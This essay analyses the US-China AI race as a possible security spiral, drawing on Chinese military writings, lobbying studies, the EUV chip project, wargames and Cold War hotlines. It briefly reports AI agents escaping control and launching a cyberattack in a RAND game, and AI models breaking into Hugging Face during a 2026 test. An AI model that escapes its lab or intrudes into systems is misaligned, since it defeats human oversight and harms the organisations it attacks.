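One long loop began in late 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset, a plan to use new technology to keep the American military ahead of its rivals. Chinese military authors noticed, and Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the study that found so much admiration for American AI, examines what they wrote. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, and read the 140 published between 1988 and 2022. Their authors were mainly officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined.

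Some of this is unsurprising, since an article about foreign military AI would almost have to discuss the country with the strongest armed forces. The timing is more interesting, because Chinese authors published very little on the subject before 2015, and their interest grew quickly after the Third Offset and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. But AI was improving fast in those years, so the interest might have come later even without American prompting.

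The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles is a 2016 analysis of AlphaGo and its military potential. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the Chinese military's National Defense University, co-wrote it. In another article that year, Hu drew lessons from AlphaGo and from Deep Green, a Pentagon research program on using computers to help commanders make decisions. He thought that China could catch up in older kinds of military technology by buying equipment and taking its time, but that AI was different. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might not leave enough time.

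In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned defense company CETC, cited the Third Offset as an attempt to widen the American lead and concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up." The earliest article in Zeng's collection made a similar argument in 1988, describing American progress on computer systems for military decisions and recommending "some sense of urgency" in China.

Americans were soon reading such authors. In 2016 China Brief, a Jamestown newsletter, published an article on Chinese perceptions of the Third Offset. Zeng cites it for the claim that Chinese strategists agreed they had to rethink their own strategy, so on this point even a study of Chinese sources depends on an American's reading of them. In the 2019 report he wrote after his trips to China, Allen quoted a Chinese military publication on what AlphaGo had shown about combat command. The quotation was good evidence that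 the Chinese military was interested in AI, and Allen had plenty more. But an American who saw only the quotation might read it as a Chinese ambition, when it was partly a reaction to a program built by Google.

By 2026 Chinese commentators were citing the American alarm. In June People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* quoted the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment for that year, which called China the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI. The article called the assessment "hysterical" and listed congressional hearings and a government evaluation of DeepSeek as other parts of a campaign to exaggerate the Chinese threat. A Chinese reader could conclude from the article that Washington was hostile without learning that Chinese officers had also been calling for urgency.

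American and Chinese claims about a race can form a loop of citations without anyone lying. The loop's main effect is to hide the order of events, which matters a great deal in a security dilemma because a state that is reacting out of fear may calm down if its rival does.

### An article about AGI in the army's newspaper

Hu returned to the subject on January 21, 2025, when he and Rong Ming published an article about AGI and war in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. The article is important evidence against the prevailing Western view that Beijing cares mainly about deployment. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the best-known skeptics of the claim that China is racing to AGI, has acknowledged that he had no insight into China's defense sector.

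The paper rejects the idea that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. It expects AGI to accelerate science, and warns that AGI could favor attackers so strongly that striking first becomes the best defense, creating "new security dilemmas." The paper says AGI might reduce miscalculation in war but might also make leaders overconfident. It doubts that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and calls for AI to remain under human control. It ends by telling readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and to guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack.

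The article's English translator gives several reasons to take Hu seriously. He held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping personally signed an order commending him. The National Defense University trains the most senior commanders, and the newspaper's editors check what they print against the military's and the party's positions. But the article is probably not a policy announcement, since it appeared on page 7 in a long-running column about future warfare and contains far more questions than answers.

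The translator also thinks Hu and Rong settle the usual argument over what 通用人工智能 means by switching to the English abbreviation "AGI" after the first mention. They probably meant something close to the American idea, but their concept seems to have been looser, because they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI," which few Americans would have done in January 2025.

Much of what they know about AGI came from abroad. They cite Geoffrey Hinton on control, the historian Yuval Noah Harari on language, and "wargaming research at Cornell University" in which AI models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Researchers from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution did that research, not Cornell. They posted it in an online archive that Cornell hosts, which journalists mistook for the source. The finding itself is accurate, but an American who quotes the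 passage to show what the Chinese military has learned about AI and nuclear war is partly quoting American research.

The article is good evidence that some influential Chinese officers have thought about AGI as a strategic danger, but weak evidence of a program to build it. It had no visible follow-up, and Chinese military authors spent the next year or so on practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek. Hu also wrote or co-wrote all three of the popular AlphaGo paper, the warning about never catching up and the PLA Daily article. They show that one respected man has worried about American AI for nearly a decade, but they show much less about how many of his colleagues share that worry.

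### Who gains from the race story

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim finished *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of the American side. It traces how technology companies had used the story of a race with China and what policies they wanted at the time. Its cases run from 2017 to the present and come from sources such as congressional hearings, newspaper advertisements and company filings. Lu then based much of her Transformer article on the study.

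One of the earliest claims of a race came from OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report cited by Lu, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just "a sales pitch." Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of tools such as facial recognition, so the project Altman described very probably did not exist.

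OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the Trump administration on AI policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and finds similar language from Anthropic and Google. But the companies and investors in Lu's article wanted quite different things.

| Who invoked China | What they wanted |
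|---|---|
| OpenAI | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |

Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite chip policies, but each presents its own as the way to beat China. So a politician who agrees that there is a race still has very little guidance on what to do, which may be why so many people find the story useful. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Lu. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues that the story wins American firms the patronage of their own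 government and perhaps others.

Politicians repeat the claim that there is a race. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in May 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating, not by adopting European-style rules. Lobbyists and advertisers then used China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Some people are paid to repeat these claims. People's Daily relied on a report in Wired by Taylor Lorenz, who found that a group called Build American AI was offering social media personalities about $5,000 for a TikTok video. Its sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard" to beat America in AI. Some who took the money didn't disclose it. A viewer who saw five such videos might think that five people reading the same script had become worried independently.

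The study traces who used the race story and what they wanted. This can show that the story was convenient for them, but not that they disbelieved it or that Congress and the White House would have acted differently without them. Lu accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

### Who gains in China

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the stronger versions of the race story are promoted almost entirely in the West. Zeng's articles are evidence against this, at least on military matters. Wang Li wrote in 2017 that the world's leading militaries expected the next arms race to be in intelligence, and that "being backward means being under the control of others."

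Wang is also the nearest Chinese equivalent to an American defense contractor who warns Congress about China. Wang's employer, CETC, would have been one of the first to benefit if the military had taken Wang's advice, and it later won more of the Chinese military's published AI contracts than any other company. A joint military research fund supported Hu's paper on AlphaGo, so researchers who thought AlphaGo mattered were already getting money to study it. Zeng finds that anxiety about the American lead regularly led such authors to ask for more state support. In a rare exception, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in a 2022 article that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces.

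There is much less evidence outside the military. The two professors who compared AlphaGo to Sputnik also said it had opened the way for new funding, and the Ministry of Science and Technology may have used AI to stay relevant. Local governments probably had less use for an American threat, because a mayor who wanted a research park could cite the 2017 plan and what neighboring cities were doing. Chinese labs can justify AGI research as part of AI+ without mentioning the United States. American companies make their case publicly to Congress and voters, whereas a Chinese company can speak privately to a few officials. Outsiders would therefore expect to see fewer appeals to a foreign threat in China even if they were equally common there.

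### Interested parties can be right

AI executives who need money have a reason to say that China is racing, whether or not it is. If an executive would make this claim 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise an analyst's estimate of the probability that China is racing from 10% to about 11%. The executive's motive makes the claim weak evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate to 5%. The analyst then has to look for better evidence elsewhere.

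Skeptics also have interests. Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington stopped worrying about China, and Chinese state media would like American warnings to look paid for. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded CSET and RAND, two of the research organizations its article names as influences on Biden's China policy.

The skeptical case also rests on fewer independent sources than it appears to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the study on which Lu's article is based and the essay in The Wire China, and he wrote the passage calling the race "a fiction". Hashim, who also co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. Counting the study, the two articles and the quoted passage as four separate findings would be the mistake that skeptics accuse Washington of making. Kyle Chan reached a similar conclusion in his own analysis, but he drew on many of the same Chinese documents.

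### Following a claim to its first source

The best way to check a claim about a race is to trace it back to someone who observed something. OpenAI's warning about 2030, for example, gives the same year as a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that China aimed to surpass the United States. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the date matches a public target in China's 2017 plan, which was to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Both American warnings may well be based on that plan, which supports a claim about China's ambition but doesn't mention AGI.

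Details can also change when a claim is cited. Zeng attributes the description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" to "some international analysts" and cites the New York Times, but the Times got it from the two professors who had advised the Chinese government. Someone who read only Zeng would think the description came from outside observers.

After finding the first source of a claim, a reader should ask whether that source would have said the same thing if the claim were false, and whether anyone looked for evidence against it. Sometimes the earliest traceable source is an unnamed official or a secret report. The claim may still be true, but more articles repeating it don't make it more likely.

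Tracing a claim works less well once people have acted on it. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed R1. They find that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, which people later cite as proof of the race. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. A House committee took R1's success as a sign that the controls were leaking, while an article on Xinhua's website presented it as a sign that they had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate. The first reading supports tighter controls, and the second supports making more chips in China. Ordinary users were less excited. Engineers on Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and Americans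 on Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price.

The effects can reach people who would rather slow down. In the summer of 2025, Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this sentence made it very hard for anyone in China to argue for safety guardrails. The participant was responding to the US government's own statement rather than to a citation loop.

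## Whether a spiral is under way

A spiral consists of many reactions like that of the Chinese participant in Shanghai, with each country responding to the other. But two countries can both speed up their AI work without reacting to each other, just as two shops on the same street may both put up lights in December.

### What to look for

Two countries may speed up together for at least three reasons other than a spiral. Their companies may be competing for customers. Their politicians may be looking for money and votes at home. Or each government may want to be first and would go as fast as it could whatever the other did, like the expanding state in Jervis's deterrence model.

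If a spiral is under way, each side's big steps should come after the other's, official documents should give the other side's steps as the reason, and larger steps should provoke larger responses.

| Explanation | Timing | Stated reason | Size of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Soon after the rival's move | The rival's move | Grows and shrinks with the rival's moves |
| Commercial competition | After a better product appears, in any country | Customers and costs | Depends on expected profit |
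| Domestic politics | Around budgets, elections and party meetings | Whatever persuades people at home | Depends on who needs the money |
| Contest for primacy | As early as possible | Leadership or national strength | As large as the state can afford |

Timing is the easiest of these tests to get wrong. If Chinese institutions announce something notable about AI once a month on average, at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one announcement will come in the month after any given American one. A journalist looking for "China's answer" will therefore usually find one, even if the two announcements are unrelated. A better test is when work on the supposed answer began.

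Stated reasons can mislead too, because a minister who wants a bigger budget will mention the foreign rival whether or not he fears it. The most useful evidence would be how a rival responded if one government eased off. A rival driven by fear should then ease off a little as well, while one that wanted primacy should press on.

### The secret lithography machine

The strongest case for a spiral is about chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen where, according to people with knowledge of the project, a team built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use light to etch the finest circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, at around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

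Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's design. One of them received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and found former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble old lithography machines while a camera films each desk. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across the country, and its employees on chip teams often sleep at work during the week. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces the right kind of light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wanted one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

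Reuters' sources made the comparison with the Manhattan Project. It is fair because the effort is concentrated, secret and directed by the state, but the goal is a machine for making chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) described the effort as an AI project in its headline. IO+'s *China's all or nothing race for chip independence* (2025) reported that Beijing used the name internally, which Reuters hadn't claimed. A reader who saw only the later versions could easily think that a secret Chinese AGI program had been revealed.

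IO+ also wrote that the Western blockade "acted as a catalyst" for the project. The American controls of October 2022 came too late to have started it. Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government drive for chip self-sufficiency, which would have begun around 2019. China began recruiting chip experts abroad that year, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and Huawei's recruiters have been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020.

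But Washington had acted before 2022. In 2018 it began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China, and in 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List. The timing fits a spiral that began with those earlier moves. It also partly fits a contest for primacy, because the 2017 AI plan had already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses. China would have wanted better chips whatever Washington did, but it would have had much less reason to assemble an EUV machine from secondhand parts if it could have bought one.

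Commercial competition is the weakest explanation for the project, because few private investors would pay to repeat ASML's work. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 but needed nearly two more decades and billions of euros before its machines produced chips for sale.

There is less evidence about stated reasons. Officials don't publish the purpose of a secret project, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. One insider said China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains." A country that feared being cut off would want that, but so would one planning to do something that it expected would get it cut off. Chinese officials have publicly complained about American controls, but they would do so in either case.

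As for size, the American ban on EUV machines was total, and China responded by trying to build the whole machine. But Reuters doesn't give yearly spending, so how much the effort grew after the much broader controls of 2022 is unclear.

Washington has also eased its chip controls once, by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, but this is a poor test of what China would do if it felt secure. Beijing restricted purchases instead of relaxing, which seems to support the view that the two countries are competing for primacy. However, a frightened government would also keep building its own chips, because Washington could stop the sales at any time and tightened other chip rules in November 2026.

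The United States and its allies are still responding. The State Department told Reuters that it had strengthened enforcement and was working with partners "to close loopholes as technology advances." The Dutch are preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff with access to sensitive technology. Washington sees its controls as a defense against Chinese weapons, but Reuters reports that they were meant to keep Chinese chipmaking at least a generation behind. Few Chinese officials are likely to see that aim as defensive. This is probably a real spiral, although both sides are also driven by ambition.

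### The science network

On December 23, 2025, China launched an AI system for scientific research. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, and the system breaks the job into steps, assigns computing power, runs simulations and writes a report. It runs on a network that links more than 30 supercomputing centers, and the network's operators say the system does in about an hour what used to take a day.

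China launched its new AI science system 29 days after Trump announced the Genesis Mission. The headline of a South China Morning Post article republished in The Star, *China launches super-powered AI science system to take on Donald Trump’s Genesis Mission*, presented the system as a reply. The article also described Genesis as Washington's answer to AI+, which Beijing had launched in August. The only evidence for either claim is the order of the dates.

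China's supercomputing network dates from 2023, and its platform opened in Tianjin in April 2024. Officials may have brought the launch forward to compete with Genesis for attention, but the work itself cannot have been a response, because 30 supercomputing centers could not have been connected in the 29 days between Genesis and the launch. The two experts whom the reporter quoted from the press conference talked about giving scientists better tools and changing how research is organized, and neither quotation mentions the United States. The system also fits AI+, which specifically called for using AI to speed up scientific discovery.

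The size of the two programs doesn't support the spiral explanation either. Genesis came with no new money, and both countries were mainly connecting computers they already had. They may have had the same idea because it was fairly obvious.

### Companies with customers

Much of what Chinese AI companies do also has an ordinary commercial explanation. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, criticizes Washington for seeing China's AI effort as a "state-directed monolith." It notes that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, with more than 100 million daily users, is competing for market share in China, that MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud. These companies would have to keep improving their models even if the American government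 took no interest in AI. Even Beijing's push to match Mythos was a reaction to a private company's product.

If a spiral were out of control, agreements between the two governments should also become rarer. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes strong suspicion on both sides but cites their November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue that began in September 2026 is further evidence that the hostility over chips hasn't yet spread to the whole relationship.

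### What happens when people play it out

Researchers have tried to simulate a race to AGI, since nobody has lived through one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which players recommend a course of action for the American president. The players receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and wants direct government support.

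Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the format in a companion report with the same main title, *Infinite Potential*. The 10 to 16 players are chosen for their careers and knowledge, play for two hours, and don't need to prepare. A facilitator leads the discussion, and note-takers record it.

The players in Two Moonshots all received the same intelligence but disagreed about how to respond. Those who thought the first country to AGI would keep its advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

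Some of the measures participants suggested would have looked alarming to Beijing, such as giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. A Chinese analyst who found out would have had good evidence of an American crash program, although the participants were responding to a Chinese one.

But nobody in the exercise played China, so it covers only one side's reaction and not China's response. The players also learn at the start that China has decided on a crash program, which real analysts would have to establish for themselves.

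The companion exercise is better evidence about misreading. Players in four runs faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control, and some of those responses ruled out others. In the second half they learned that runaway AI agents had carried out the attack. That scenario is less far-fetched than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If they had broken into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might well have suspected Washington first.

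RAND designed another game, Breakwater, to study the danger of a spiral more directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game is meant to explore when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND calls its findings from the early plays initial observations and hypotheses, so it is too soon to put much weight on them.

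The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In the standard version, two teams play countries and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree" that shows which advances lead to which. A facilitator then determines the outcome.

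Races in these games tended to be destabilizing. Teams often made international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable, and the real chip controls seem to have had roughly the same effect. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) adds that governments in the games that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying a radically powerful AI.

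These findings come from the reflections of three senior facilitators who knew the game well and in some cases had helped create it. The game was built mainly for teaching, and one of its purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Its technology tree already includes powerful AI, so the game can't show whether such AI is likely to arrive.

Games also exaggerate how often people act. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that they give players a strong bias toward action, and that designers can't easily control for players' backgrounds or moods. A player with two hours to handle a crisis will want to do something, whereas a president can wait and ask for another report.

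The samples are also small. If none of six runs ended in war, the true chance of war per run could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. After 43 peaceful games, it could still be about 7%. These odds would also be for players, who lose nothing if they start a war. Games are more useful for learning what people would argue about. In Two Moonshots, players argued about how long a lead would last, which also decides the outcome in most of the mathematical models.

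### The case for assuming the worst

A government can be caught in a spiral and also be right about its rival. Several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and China's government openly aims to be first in AI by 2030. CSIS's *Red Kraken* interprets Xi's July 2026 speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. Loke's interpretation of the same speech is nearly the opposite, but a cautious official can't simply assume that the more comforting interpretation is correct.

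A country can also race without misreading anyone, as both sides do in Root's prisoner's dilemma.

The Shenzhen laboratory shows that China can run a secret crash program involving former employees of a foreign company and keep it out of the press for years. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, though the prototype probably already existed. He may still be right about a machine that makes good chips in quantity. But people who say there is no sign of a secret Chinese AGI program should now be less confident that they would have seen one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that such a program exists, then looks for evidence and finds none. His estimate should fall to about 2% if a program would have come to light 80% of the time, but only to about 7% if it would have come to light 30% of the time.

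Supporters of the chip controls can add that acting on their suspicions has worked. Reuters' sources said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. If China was going to seek independence anyway, the controls delayed it and caused little hostility that would not have arisen without them.

This is a serious argument, but acting on the worst assumption can help make it true. In the worked example, a state that sees a 40% chance that its rival will race expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back, so it races. That calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. Suppose that half of the rivals that would have held back start racing once they see the state do so. The chance of a mutual race is then 70%, and racing is worth 2.3, less than the 2.4 from holding back, so the state should hold back.

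The answer changes again if the leader thinks second place is permanent and values it at −7. Holding back is then worth −0.4, and he should race even though he knows he is provoking his rival. So the case for acting on the worst assumption depends heavily on the belief that a lead would be permanent, and the evidence for that is weak. A leader who doubts it might still not want to risk his country on being right.

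Preparing for the worst is easier to defend than acting as if it had already happened. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that Washington should plan for crises that AI might cause, not that it should assume the worst about China. It points out that American leaders foresaw many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and the Russian invasion of Ukraine but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces could take. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, partly by making its AI industry harder to cripple. A backup power supply for a data center is useful whether or not China is racing, and it gives Beijing little to fear. A secret project to reach AGI first would also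 be useful if China were racing, but if China were not, the project would give it one more reason to start.

### Striking first

The most extreme outcome of a spiral is a preventive attack, in which a state uses force to stop its rival's progress before it is too late. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, says the methods could include missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is or what it could do. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a leader who believed otherwise might still attack. Mueller cites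 Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because it thought its situation would only get worse, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race might feel much the same. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), his co-author David Frelinger says that countries can frighten themselves because the contest is all about expectations. Yet Mueller doesn't think an attack is likely. China's leaders may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case bombing the laboratories would destroy what they hoped to steal. A large attack on a nuclear power would also be obviously dangerous, and leaders seldom take such risks knowingly. He is more worried about small attacks that a government thinks it can deny, such as setting fire to a data center or secretly corrupting a lab's software. These are harder to deter, and a state that already suspected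 its rival might mistake an accident for an attack.

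## Confidence-building measures for AI programs

If a large Chinese data center burned down, officials in Beijing would want to know within hours whether Americans had set the fire. They would need someone to ask and a reason to believe the answer. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with ships, military exercises and missile tests. They gradually agreed on confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and visits, which lower the risk of misreading the other side's actions without limiting either side's capabilities. *America First Meets Safety First*, published by AI Frontiers, points out that the two countries set up hotlines while still competing for nuclear dominance.

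### From the 1963 hotline to an AI incident channel

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded cables home by Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teletype, a machine that prints typed messages. They chose writing over speech partly because an interpreter's mistake could cause the kind of misunderstanding they wanted to avoid.

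The hotline worked well during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and American carrier planes took off to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going, so that nobody there would think they were joining the war. It was much less useful in December 1979, when President Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan and Brezhnev lied in reply. He said the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, who had just killed the Afghan president.

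In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up risk reduction centers. Their staff pass on routine notices about missiles and inspections day and night, so a message from the other capital does not in itself cause alarm. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same link for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, though it is hard to tell whether the warning made any difference.

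The AI version of the Cold War hotline is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026. Its most obvious use would be in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but with a Chinese victim. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help but doesn't see how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In 1967 the Soviets could check what the Americans told them by watching where the American planes went. An official who says that AI agents escaped from a laboratory could support the claim only with records of what the agents did, and those records might reveal how the laboratory's systems work.

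The investor Stephen Wu also asked what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. A stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash could all qualify, and each would need a different person to answer the call.

### Signals at sea and a shared glossary

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often crowded and chased each other, and a captain had to guess whether a gun pointed at him was harassment or the start of an attack. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and gave both navies signals for announcing their maneuvers. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints in private. By the US Navy's count, dangerous encounters fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s.

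The agreement covered ships, so it did not apply to the mock bombing run over a Soviet island in 1983. It also did not settle where ships could go. In 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet government said the Americans had no right to enter.

An agreed glossary would help the two countries understand each other on AI, as the signals helped ships. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends talks on terminology to reduce misunderstandings caused by different concepts. A useful glossary would distinguish between versatile AI, human-level AI, self-improving AI, and superintelligence. An American who found 通用人工智能 in a Chinese plan could then look up what the planners officially meant.

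A ship's captain wants approaching ships to understand his signals, but a politician may prefer a term that different audiences can interpret differently. "General-purpose AI" sounds harmless to a foreign ministry and ambitious to a scientist who wants a grant. A government can also rename the whole field whenever it likes, as the White House showed in September.

### Advance notice

NATO and the Soviet bloc each worried that the other might disguise an invasion as an exercise. Under the 1986 Stockholm rules, 35 countries agreed to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to state its general purpose. They also agreed to invite observers to the larger exercises, and each had to accept a few inspections a year. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The rules applied only to troops in the field, so they wouldn't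 have covered an exercise for headquarters staff like Able Archer.

Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have also given each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Russia said it would keep sending the notices even after it suspended its last major nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023. But a notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Norway had told Moscow that it would launch a scientific rocket, but nobody told the Russian radar crews. When they detected the rocket in January 1995, the alarm reached President Yeltsin.

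The AI equivalent of missile launch notices would be notice of very large training runs, with a statement of each program's purpose. This would be much harder to enforce. Satellites can see the flash of a missile launch, so a government that launches without notice gets caught, but a training run looks like any other heavy use of a data center.

### Visits

Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The Open Skies treaty was not signed until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. From 2002 its members made more than 1,500 unarmed flights to look for secret concentrations of troops, and any member could get copies of the photographs. The flights were most useful to small countries without satellites. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted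 some flights, and Russia left the following year.

Inspectors would learn much less from visiting an AI laboratory than from flying over a tank column. They could count machines and measure electricity use without learning what kind of model was being trained. Outside evaluators, who test finished models, would learn more, but only about the models they were given. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of an AI's ability to conduct cyberattacks could also help train an AI to conduct them.

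### One notice, worked through

Suppose the two governments agree to tell each other about any training run that will use at least 10^27 operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, can do 10^20 operations a second. It would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. Its government would send the other a short form thirty days before the run starts.

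| Entry | What it explains to a worried rival | What a spy learns | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations in total | Why a much larger model may appear soon | How ambitious the company is | A run split into parts that each fall below the limit |
| Start and finish dates | Why the site is suddenly busy | The cluster's speed, and so how well the company uses its chips | More training after the "finish" |
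| Location | Which building satellites are looking at | Where and when to send a saboteur | A second run in rented data centers abroad |
| Purpose: a general assistant for sale | That the company has customers in mind | Very little | Almost anything, since the same model can do military work |

The purpose entry is the least useful, because a government with a crash program would write the same thing as one without. But the notice could still help analysts interpret other evidence. If American satellites found a huge active cluster in China, an analyst could conclude little from it unless there was a notice system to check it against. A government with no crash program might fail to announce such a cluster 5% of the time, through carelessness, while a government with a crash program might leave it out 60% of the time. An analyst who initially put the probability of a crash program at 10%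 should raise it to 57% if the cluster is missing from the notices, and lower it to about 4% if it is listed.

A notification system works best when each side can find the other's computing clusters independently, so that the notices need only match what it finds. A side that can train at unmonitored sites could cheat with little risk of being caught.

The limit would also go out of date quickly. If better methods cut the computing a given model needs by two-thirds every year, after two years a company could get the same result with about 1.1 × 10^26 operations and wouldn't have to tell anyone.

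### Enough to reassure, too much to be safe

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the underlying difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but an inspector who sees that much may also see where the state is weak. If reassurance requires more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides won't reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in Iraq after 1991, where Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help the Americans bomb him.

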